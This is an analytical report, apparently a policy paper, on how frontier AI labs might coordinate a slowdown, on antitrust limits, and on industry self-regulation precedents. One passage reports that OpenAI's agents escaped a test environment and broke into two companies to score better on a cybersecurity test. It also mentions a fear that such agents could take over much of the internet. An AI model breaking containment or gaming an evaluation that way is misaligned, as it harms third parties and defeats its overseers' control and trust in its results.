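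Gan's explanation of why labs race is less certain. Removing the prize from the basic model closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if labs first have to account for all the danger they add, removing the prize closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if a full-speed race carries a 25% risk. If that risk is below about 12%, labs would choose to go faster than the model's 50% even without a prize. In surveys of AI researchers, the median risk estimate is 5% to 10%, though those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

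The model's most important assumption is that time makes AI safer. Half of ordinary safety learning in the model needs no dedicated computing power, so labs keep learning as long as they wait. If safety research taught them nothing, slowing the race would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the race. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who might overtake all three labs during the delay.

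A common rule with no time limit is closer to a halt than a slowdown, since only 0.06% of computing power would go to capability research. A rule with a 12-month limit is a better guide to what companies might accept. It would cut the risk by 28 points, compared with 18 if only one lab almost stopped its capability research.

### Working together against copying

Rivals find it easier to cooperate against an outsider. The clearest example is OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sharing information about copied models through the Frontier Model Forum. Hindustan Times reported in April 2026 that OpenAI had confirmed its part in the sharing and pointed to a memo in which it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Anthropic had named DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot and MiniMax, in February.

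The free-rider problem is weaker when companies share warnings about suspicious customers. A company that warns its rivals gives up very little and can expect similar warnings in return. If the warnings work, companies outside the coalition lose the most. Cybersecurity firms have shared information about attackers on this basis for years.

Coalitions may deliver where safety and profit agree. No coalition has arranged a slowdown in development, which would reduce each company's sales and perhaps weaken its place in the market. Sharing information about copying protects profits, and three fierce competitors are doing it.

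The claim has problems, though. Nobody has published evidence that the sharing has reduced copying, so it may have delivered nothing beyond the exchange itself. The three companies also haven't shown how much Chinese developers depend on copying. Profit wasn't enough to secure full cooperation, because the companies held back information for fear of breaking competition law. Coalitions have also produced things that bring no obvious profit, such as the safety frameworks that four companies published in the month of the Seoul deadline.

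The evidence suggests that coalitions can get members to do things that don't put them at a disadvantage to other members, such as publishing a framework or agreeing on a threshold for biological risk. A slowdown avoids that disadvantage only if every serious competitor takes part.

A good counterexample would be a company that delayed a valuable product at a coalition's request while its rivals went ahead. OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026, as described below, but it decided to do so on its own after an accident.

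### The dispute over pacing

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In June, Good Morning America asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a newer company statement on pausing. He replied that countries and AI labs would all have to agree for a pause to be effective, an argument that would justify the February decision.

Gan's figures partly support Amodei. A pause by one lab would achieve about a quarter of what a common rule could, and that lab would probably lose its lead. But a promise to pause alone is useful mainly when competitors haven't agreed to stop, and if each company waits for the others, none will pause.

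Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how the idea of slowing down spread that summer. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, OpenAI then paused part of its training, slowed development more broadly and stopped work on its next Astra model.

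A week later, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". As Willison reports, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any company from slowing down alone. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

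Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The free-rider example has this structure, but the companies may be in a different situation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a KU Leuven and Future of Life Institute model of a two-player race. In "Trust", one of the model's four scenarios, both players would rather pause, but each fears the other will take advantage.

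A coalition needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would cheat even if it were sure its rivals would not. In the "Trust" scenario, good evidence that the others had slowed down could be enough. The employees' statement sounds more like "Trust", but signing it required nothing of their companies, so it is weak evidence of what those companies would do with a chance to get ahead.

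### Amodei's plan and its reception

On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve AI more slowly. One reason he gave was that progress had become much faster since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors. The other was his fear that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as badly behaved as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet.

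Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can learn far more from today's models than from those of 2023. Gan's results depend on the same assumption about time and safety. Amodei's forecast about the internet is harder to assess. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he never explained how he reached it from a test run with safeguards switched off.

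His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed immediately and alone to the first step, which might embarrass the company but does little to slow it down. The second step, which limits speed, depends on competitors. The plan therefore fits the incentives of the race quite closely. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei also wrote that regulation would be the most effective way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

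Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it but said the details needed work. None of the three named a date or a limit on speed. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a joint standards body before the essay appeared.

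Meta and Nvidia opposed it. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thought each company should be responsible for its own products. Jensen Huang called AI safety an engineering problem for companies to solve and warned that regulation could slow innovation. The Accord, which Zuckerberg reportedly drafted two weeks later, is much closer to this position than to Amodei's.

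Both opponents had commercial reasons for their view. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to race, although Gan's common rule would move computing power to customers rather than leave it idle. Meta would find it harder to catch up if everyone had to move at the same speed. But commercial position doesn't explain the whole dispute. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes Anthropic as winning the race, which would put OpenAI, Google and xAI behind it, yet the heads of all three supported the essay.

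Alliances changed with the issue. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July Huang persuaded Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft to sign a letter in favour of models whose weights anyone can download. Two of those companies backed Amodei in September.

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow the race to the pace of the common rule. If every lab published its findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no reason to hurry. Companies that publish weights are much less open than that. They can keep their research methods secret, and they usually release a model after they have finished using it to gain a lead.

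### Rules that protect the leaders

Cohere, a smaller competitor of Anthropic, published *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* the day after Amodei's essay. In it, chief executive Aidan Gomez called the coordination Amodei proposed a "cartel". He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected that a few dominant companies would write them and decide how fast everyone else could move.

Gomez gave two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved three firms to rate bonds for its capital rules, without publishing criteria that would let others qualify. By his account there were still only three 25 years later. The firms were paid by the companies whose bonds they rated, and they later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. In 1985, European car makers won an exemption from competition rules after arguing that modern cars were too complex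 and dangerous for just anyone to sell or repair.

The first precedent is as much a warning about who pays outside assessors as about who writes the rules. Gomez also has a commercial interest, because his company, Cohere, competes with the companies he criticised. Its safety framework received the lowest score of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues assessed. He may still be right about cartels, but Cohere would probably find strict rules more expensive than Anthropic would.

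Il Foglio argues that a company is at a disadvantage if it alone accepts a costly restriction, but can come out ahead if the government then imposes the same restriction on everyone, because its rivals are less able to bear the cost. If outside evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million.

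The economist Bruce Yandle called the alliances behind such rules "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales out of conviction, and bootleggers supported them because the bans brought in customers. Il Foglio complains that Anthropic plays both roles.

Amodei had already answered a similar charge in August, writing that whether regulation protects big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of" (Fortune, 2026). In the full post, archived by The Code, he wrote that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. His main example was SB 53, a California law Anthropic supported, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million.

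This kind of exemption largely answers the argument about costs, since the smaller company in the example above would pay nothing. It doesn't answer Gomez's complaint about who writes the rules, because large companies could still choose standards that suit their own methods. A growing company would also face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

With two labs instead of three, the race in Gan's model takes almost 28 months and the risk of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four or five, it takes less than 15 months and the risk rises to 81%. A rule that drove out challengers could therefore both protect the leaders and make catastrophe less likely. But the model leaves out prices and the harm to consumers from reduced competition, so it can't show whether such a rule would be worthwhile.

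Others doubted that the companies should be in charge at all. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives cause a race to the bottom, but saw little reason to let Anthropic set the pace while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karadeglia and Lord (2026) report in *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* that Gomez wanted the public and governments to find solutions in consultation with industry.

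*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged agreement to slow AI. The Trump administration dismissed AI companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

### When safety pays

Competition can also reward careful companies. In the free-rider example, a careless company could face the penalty above 2 without a government or coalition imposing it, if customers took their business elsewhere, insurers charged it more, or employees resigned.

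Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which companies compete on safety. Anthropic's success gives the idea some support. Karpf notes that by September 2026 the company had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was beating OpenAI. A reputation for caution didn't prevent this, but customers may simply have preferred Anthropic's models. They also stayed after the company dropped its pause commitments, so they can't have cared very much about those.

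Customers are most likely to pay for safety that protects them. Gomez's company sells to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries, where a failure could badly damage the buyer. A bank can test whether a model leaks its clients' data and refuse to buy one that does. It has less reason to pay extra for a model that won't help a stranger make a pathogen, and it would struggle to test for that.

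Insurers have a similar difficulty. They could give AI companies a discount for taking precautions, as they do for factories with sprinklers, but only if they could see which companies took them and estimate how much they helped. Insurers can estimate the benefit of sprinklers from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. A loss big enough to bankrupt a developer would also probably exceed the limit of any policy. Insurance seems better suited to frequent, moderate harms, such as AI agents breaking into computer systems.

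Skilled employees may have more influence than customers because they are hard to replace and can see things customers can't. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all", which added to the pressure on every company. Yet the employees who signed the July statement mostly kept working and asked the government to act. They seem to have agreed that one company could achieve little by slowing down, so employees may have more influence when they press for a rule that applies to all companies.

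The strongest commercial argument for safety is that one company's disaster also hurts its competitors. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cited airlines as competitors that help each other on safety. A crash may put passengers off flying altogether, so every airline has a reason to prevent the next one. Amodei similarly urged all frontier developers to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to them.

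However, shared damage also makes free riding attractive. In the example, a company skips the precaution because its rivals bear two-thirds of the loss. It would take the precaution if it had to bear more than 10 of the 24, or about 42%. Losses therefore protect the public when they fall mainly on the company responsible. OpenAI's break-in had some of this effect, since OpenAI itself had to interrupt its training and then faced a lawsuit.

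A shared reputation gives companies a reason to expel members that endanger the rest, but the early years of Responsible Care show that they may not do so.

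## What competition law lets rival AI companies agree on

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, assumes that customers do best when companies compete. Rivals that agree not to compete can charge more for a worse product. The main American statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, therefore prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade", with no general exception for safety. A company can decide on its own to release its models as slowly as it likes, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees on the pace with a competitor.

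Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, are illegal outright, or *per se*, and courts normally won't consider the companies' reasons for making them. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

Suppose three AI companies agree to hold back their next models for six months. If a court treats this as an ordinary restriction of output, the companies lose once the other side proves they agreed. If the court instead applies the rule of reason, they could still win, perhaps by showing that the delay produced more reliable models that more customers wanted to buy.

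Preventing a disaster might not legally justify an agreement between rivals to limit competition. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that engineers who competed on price would design unsafe structures, but the Court treated this as an argument against competition itself. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited the case as a reason to doubt that safety benefits can legally make up for lost competition.

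The federal government, state attorneys general and private customers can all sue, and customers who win can normally recover three times their loss.

### From shared warnings to an agreed slowdown

The table ranks five things a coalition might do, from lowest to highest legal risk. It relies mainly on *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) and a legal analysis published by Mondaq. The ranking is approximate because a court would look at the details of each agreement.

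| Activity | Legal risk | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical data about threats, such as jailbreaks | Low | Including prices, customers or release dates |
| Running common tests | Low | Giving testers access to unreleased models that reveal a rival's plans |
| Setting common minimum standards | Low to medium | Shutting out competitors, or promising not to exceed the minimum |
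| Coordinating release dates | High | Promising to wait for a competitor |
| Agreeing to slow development | Very high, and possibly banned outright | Leaving the companies free to decide when and for how long |

A short exchange of emails could turn a low-risk safety warning into a serious competition law problem. Suppose Company A warns Company B about a jailbreak and adds that it will delay its next model until April to fix the weakness. The date is commercially sensitive because B now knows how long it has before a competing product appears. If B replies that it will wait until April too, the two companies may have agreed to restrict output. A could have warned B about the jailbreak without mentioning the date.

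The risk of a pause also depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead examines four versions of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023, in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- **Each company decides for itself.** This carries little risk because there is no agreement, even if public pressure pushes every company to pause.
- **The companies sign a contract to pause together.** A court might well ban this outright as a restriction of output.
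- **Each company hires the same auditor** and promises to pause if any developer's model fails. This is still risky, because one company's failure holds back another's product. But an independent auditor and objective tests would give the companies a better argument for the rule of reason.
- **A law requires the pause.** Companies that obey it don't violate antitrust law.

By this reasoning, the White House Accord's clause on external auditors looks fairly safe, as long as a bad audit at Google doesn't affect what OpenAI may release.

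AI companies could defend a joint pause by citing a 1984 case about college sports. The Supreme Court declined to apply the outright ban to an agreement among college teams, because a game can't exist unless competitors agree on its rules. AI companies might similarly argue that nobody will accept very powerful AI without common limits. However, they already sell AI without such limits, and the colleges still lost under the rule of reason.

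Coalitions also take a legal risk when they keep benefits from competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* describes Project Glasswing, a consortium in which Anthropic gave members exclusive access to a powerful unreleased model to find security flaws in critical infrastructure. An article in ProMarket argued that this could violate the Sherman Act. The exclusive benefits that attract members to a coalition may therefore also make the coalition easier to sue. Common safety thresholds raise a similar concern, because a company that helps set one can influence when a competitor's model passes.

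### What existing law protects

Several legal tools already give companies some protection.

| Tool | What it protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 federal statement on cybersecurity | Sharing technical information about threats, which the agencies thought unlikely to break the law | The pace of development, models' capabilities and release dates |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Exchanging threat indicators and defences for cybersecurity purposes | Other dangers, such as a model's help with a biological weapon |
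| Business review letter | A specific plan that the Justice Department says it does not intend to challenge | A later change of mind, and lawsuits by others |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 | Joint research and testing, and the work of standards bodies, from an outright ban | Restrictions on releasing products, and agreements to divide a market |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust law, issued the 2014 statement. It distinguished technical details, such as the signature of an attack, from information about prices, customers or business plans. Much of what the Frontier Model Forum's members share about jailbreaks seems to fall into the safer, technical category. Judges may find the agencies' reading of the law persuasive but don't have to follow it.

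The 2015 Act is stronger because it is a true exemption, which also blocks private lawsuits. However, it has an expiry date, so companies can rely on it only while Congress keeps renewing it.

To get a business review letter, companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it won't say. Felstead found no legal barrier to AI companies asking for a letter, and suggests they may fear that the department won't say whether it would sue. A company would then have told the government about its plan without receiving any assurance.

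The 1993 Act guarantees that courts will use the rule of reason for joint research. Companies that notify the government in advance can also limit any damages to the actual loss, so the members of a project that cost customers $100 million would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. But the guarantee covers joint research only if it is done under a contract, so informal cooperation might not qualify. Felstead thinks the Act probably covers shared tests but not a pause. He proposes an amendment to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review.

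The Act's rules for standards bodies favour multi-stakeholder coalitions. They protect an organisation only if its procedures are open and balance the interests involved, a condition that a body like the Partnership on AI would meet more easily than one that six companies control. The protection covers the organisation but not the companies that take part in it.

Companies had broader guidance until December 2024, when the two agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines included "safety zones" for groups with no more than 20% of a market and for research that at least three independent rivals could match. A group of the leading AI companies would probably have exceeded the 20% limit, but the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations outside the zones. The agencies asked for public comments on a replacement in February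 2026 and, according to AI Central, had not issued one by July.

### European rules

The European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its law explicitly covers *concerted practices*, in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European officials consider concerted practices or an exchange of information enough for a case about pricing software. AI companies that swapped release plans could therefore face a competition case in Europe even if they never promised each other anything. American law can reach some of the same conduct, because courts can infer an agreement from how companies behave.

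EU law is more explicit about which benefits can justify an agreement. Companies can defend an agreement that promotes technical progress if customers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and enough competition remains. A separate regulation exempts many joint research projects between competitors with a combined market share of up to 25%, though the leading AI companies might exceed that.

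In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by revealing the agreement. The companies' joint work on the exhaust-cleaning technology itself was legitimate. AI companies could break competition law in the same way if they agreed on a minimum safety test and promised not to do more.

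### The request for an exemption

In September 2026, the dispute over pacing AI development became partly a dispute over antitrust law. In an essay on 12 September, Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Sam Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. A few days later, his policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and needed no waiver to do so. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to be about cooperating on safety, not a general slowdown.

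A waiver for conversations would not cover an agreement to slow down that came out of them. Law360 reported that AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown.

Officials were unenthusiastic. On 15 September FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted to keep competitors out. Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

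Two days after Ferguson's remark, Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. He said none had asked for one, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department was also considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI.

Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who led the FTC and the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, thought existing law was enough. Khan wrote that "there's no AI exemption from laws already on the books". According to Mondaq, Kanter argued that genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Both have long experience of enforcing the law, but they were in charge when the agencies withdrew the collaboration guidelines. Companies could fairly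 reply that the withdrawal made it harder to know what the law allows.

Most of the experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance. One said industries had long used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrower measure than the companies had requested, which would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. In September Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added the proposal to the annual defence bill.

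The Justice Department issued new AI guidance on 3 December. According to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026), it concerns how prosecutors evaluate a company's own compliance programme, which is a different question from what rivals may agree on.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would reduce the value of a subscription.

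The subscribers accept that AI may be dangerous and don't object to a company slowing down alone or asking Congress for rules. But they argue in their complaint, quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

The subscribers' main evidence is the July employees' statement and the endorsements of Amodei's essay by Altman, Musk and Hassabis, all of which are public. The companies can reply that supporting an idea, without setting a date or a limit on speed, is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. Courts have also held that rivals don't break the Sherman Act merely by reacting to each other in similar ways. Private messages in which the companies agreed on a date or a limit would make the subscribers' case much stronger.

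The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. They would need evidence that better models would have reached them sooner without the alleged agreement, which is the same kind of counterfactual that evaluating a coalition requires. This could be hard to prove. In a recent case, consumers claimed that Google's deals to be the default search engine had held back innovation, but a judge dismissed their claims because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

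By mid-November, the reported disputes in the subscribers' case were still about procedure. SpaceXAI wanted to separate its case from the other defendants' and invoke arbitration, a private alternative to court. The subscribers opposed this. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to separate the company's case. That decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

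Four days earlier, non-profits had sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, as described in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026). The four companies now face both this lawsuit and the one alleging that they agreed to slow down.

### A real barrier or an excuse?

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The best evidence for this view is that companies have done a lot without one. The Frontier Model Forum's members have shared threat information since March 2025, and later that year OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. A company can also hire an auditor or delay a model on its own without anyone's permission. No company had contacted Woodward's office by the time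 he offered a meeting, and one would expect at least one to have done so if antitrust law were the main thing holding them back.

That last piece of evidence is weaker than it sounds, because Woodward spoke only five days after Amodei's essay. But Anthropic had been asking the government for clearer antitrust rules since 2024, so it had plenty of time to request a business review letter. However, these early requests also suggest that its antitrust concern was more than an excuse invented during the dispute over pacing.

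There is also good evidence that legal fear has stopped some cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reportedly held back information about copied models because they were unsure what the law allowed. When a reporter asked the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division about their cooperation in April 2026, he declined to discuss it specifically but said such sharing was "certainly something that we monitor in the AI space" (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)). A cautious company lawyer could reasonably have taken this as a warning. The subscribers' lawsuit then showed that a company could be sued even over public statements of support.

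Whether competition law stands in the way therefore depends on what the companies want to do. For warnings, shared tests and open standards, the main legal problem is uncertainty, and updated guidance could remove much of it. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, similarly argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An agreed slowdown is the step that would reduce risk most in Gan's model, but guidance probably couldn't protect the companies legally, because customers could still sue. They would need a law that allows or requires the slowdown.

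A company could show that its concern about antitrust law is genuine by asking the Justice Department for a business review letter on one specific plan, such as exchanging near-miss reports that omit release dates. If the department refused to say whether it would sue, the company would have much better evidence that the law was the obstacle.

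## Outside checks, penalties and legal backing

AI companies don't need an antitrust exemption to let outsiders inspect them. Six of them promised in the White House Accord to hire external auditors, but a company that ignores a bad audit risks only its reputation. Coalitions in some older industries went further by combining independent inspections with penalties for breaking the rules and backing from a government or court.

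| Body | Who checks | What a breach can cost | Legal backing |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO (US nuclear plants) | INPO staff and engineers from other companies | Higher insurance premiums and embarrassment among peers | A regulator can shut the plant |
| FINRA (US brokers) | FINRA's own examiners | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Federal law requires most brokers to join |
| Bangladesh Accord (clothing factories) | Independent engineers | Lost customers for factories, arbitration for brands | Courts can enforce the arbitrators' decisions |
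| White House Accord (frontier AI) | An auditor, but the text leaves open who picks it | Reputation | None |

### INPO and the nuclear industry

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every nuclear plant, so each company cared how the others ran theirs. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO.

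About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including engineers borrowed from other companies. The team watches crews at work for about two weeks and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO keeps its reports from the public, but chief executives learn at a private annual meeting how their plants compare. A bad rating can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums.

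INPO can't close a plant, though. It had criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it in March 1987 after learning that operators had slept on duty. In January 1988, INPO's president sent the plant's owner a damning letter, and the company's president and chairman left within months. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* that INPO's influence depended on having a regulator that could step in.

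American reactors improved greatly in INPO's first two decades, going from about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 88% in 2000. Automatic emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from around seven a year to less than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it isn't possible to measure how much from these figures, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the regulator tightened its own rules after the same accident.

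Peer inspectors also miss serious damage. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. INPO and the regulator had both inspected the plant regularly without finding it.

Secrecy may help INPO because engineers can speak more frankly to colleagues than to the press. The public can tolerate it because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects the same plants and publishes its findings. If an AI coalition kept its ratings secret as INPO does, but had no equivalent regulator, outsiders would have no published findings to consult.

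### FINRA and delegated power

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines the firms and penalizes violations. Its power comes from federal law. A firm that sells securities to the public generally has to be a member, so expulsion can end its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

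In June 2021, FINRA used this power to fine the trading app Robinhood $57 million and order it to pay customers about $12.6 million for failures that included misleading information and system outages.

Penalties haven't eliminated misconduct among American financial advisers. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. The study doesn't show how much worse advisers would have behaved without FINRA. The study was possible because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, which no AI coalition does for its members.

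Delegated power also has legal limits. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed the decision. A private body that can put a company out of business may have to accept close government control, which some AI companies would dislike as much as direct regulation.

### Binding promises in Bangladesh

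On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them clothing workers. Private auditors had visited factories inside it. Within weeks of the collapse, international brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 1,600 factories.

Brands joined the Bangladesh Accord voluntarily, but their promises under it were binding. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. Unions held half the seats on the steering committee. They could also take a brand to arbitration and enforce the decision in court.

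In 2016, two global union federations filed cases against two brands for failing to get suppliers to make repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, most of it to repair factories.

By the end of 2018, factories had fixed about 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections, according to the Accord. Many repairs came years late, and only a minority of factories had finished all their repairs. Still, engineers can verify that a fire door has been repaired, so these figures are much better evidence of effectiveness than counts of meetings or signatories.

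It is less clear that arbitration was responsible. A rival scheme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which included Walmart and Gap, didn't let unions take brands to arbitration, yet it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by late 2018. The two schemes covered different factories and checked their own results, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But both used inspections and the threat of lost business, which may have mattered more to factory owners than an arbitration clause between brands and unions.

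The economist Laura Boudreau tested that threat in a randomised trial with the Alliance's brands, published in 2024. The brands enforced a Bangladeshi law on worker safety committees at a random subset of 84 factories and left the rest for later. Compliance rose where the brands enforced the law, and measured safety improved slightly. The trial shows that private companies can make a public law more effective.

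The White House Accord has no equivalent of the unions, so if Google hired an auditor and ignored its findings, nobody outside the company could bring a claim under the agreement. AI companies could add such a right by contract. For example, each could deposit $500 million and lose part of it if an arbitrator found that it had broken a specific promise. They would have to limit these promises to safety practices, since penalizing early releases would raise serious antitrust problems.

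### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to build their own standing body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027.

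In the most detailed reports, from late September, the body was still a plan, and its organisers were discussing who might lead it. Their list reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, though the organisers hadn't yet approached everyone on it. Four tasks appear in the account by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*:

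- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice
- certifying independent auditors

The third task could be the most useful. Someone has to decide what "robust internal controls" means, and a standing body could do so before a dispute arises.

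The organisers hadn't decided whether SAFA would test models itself, how it would share the work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or who could join. The Center, a government body, already does some testing, but ETV Bharat reports doubts within the industry about its expertise and funding.

Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers are also unsettled. Unlike FINRA, SAFA would have no law making membership compulsory, so a developer it expelled could keep selling its models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a US-backed body in July, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulator. The companies turned to a purely private body after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

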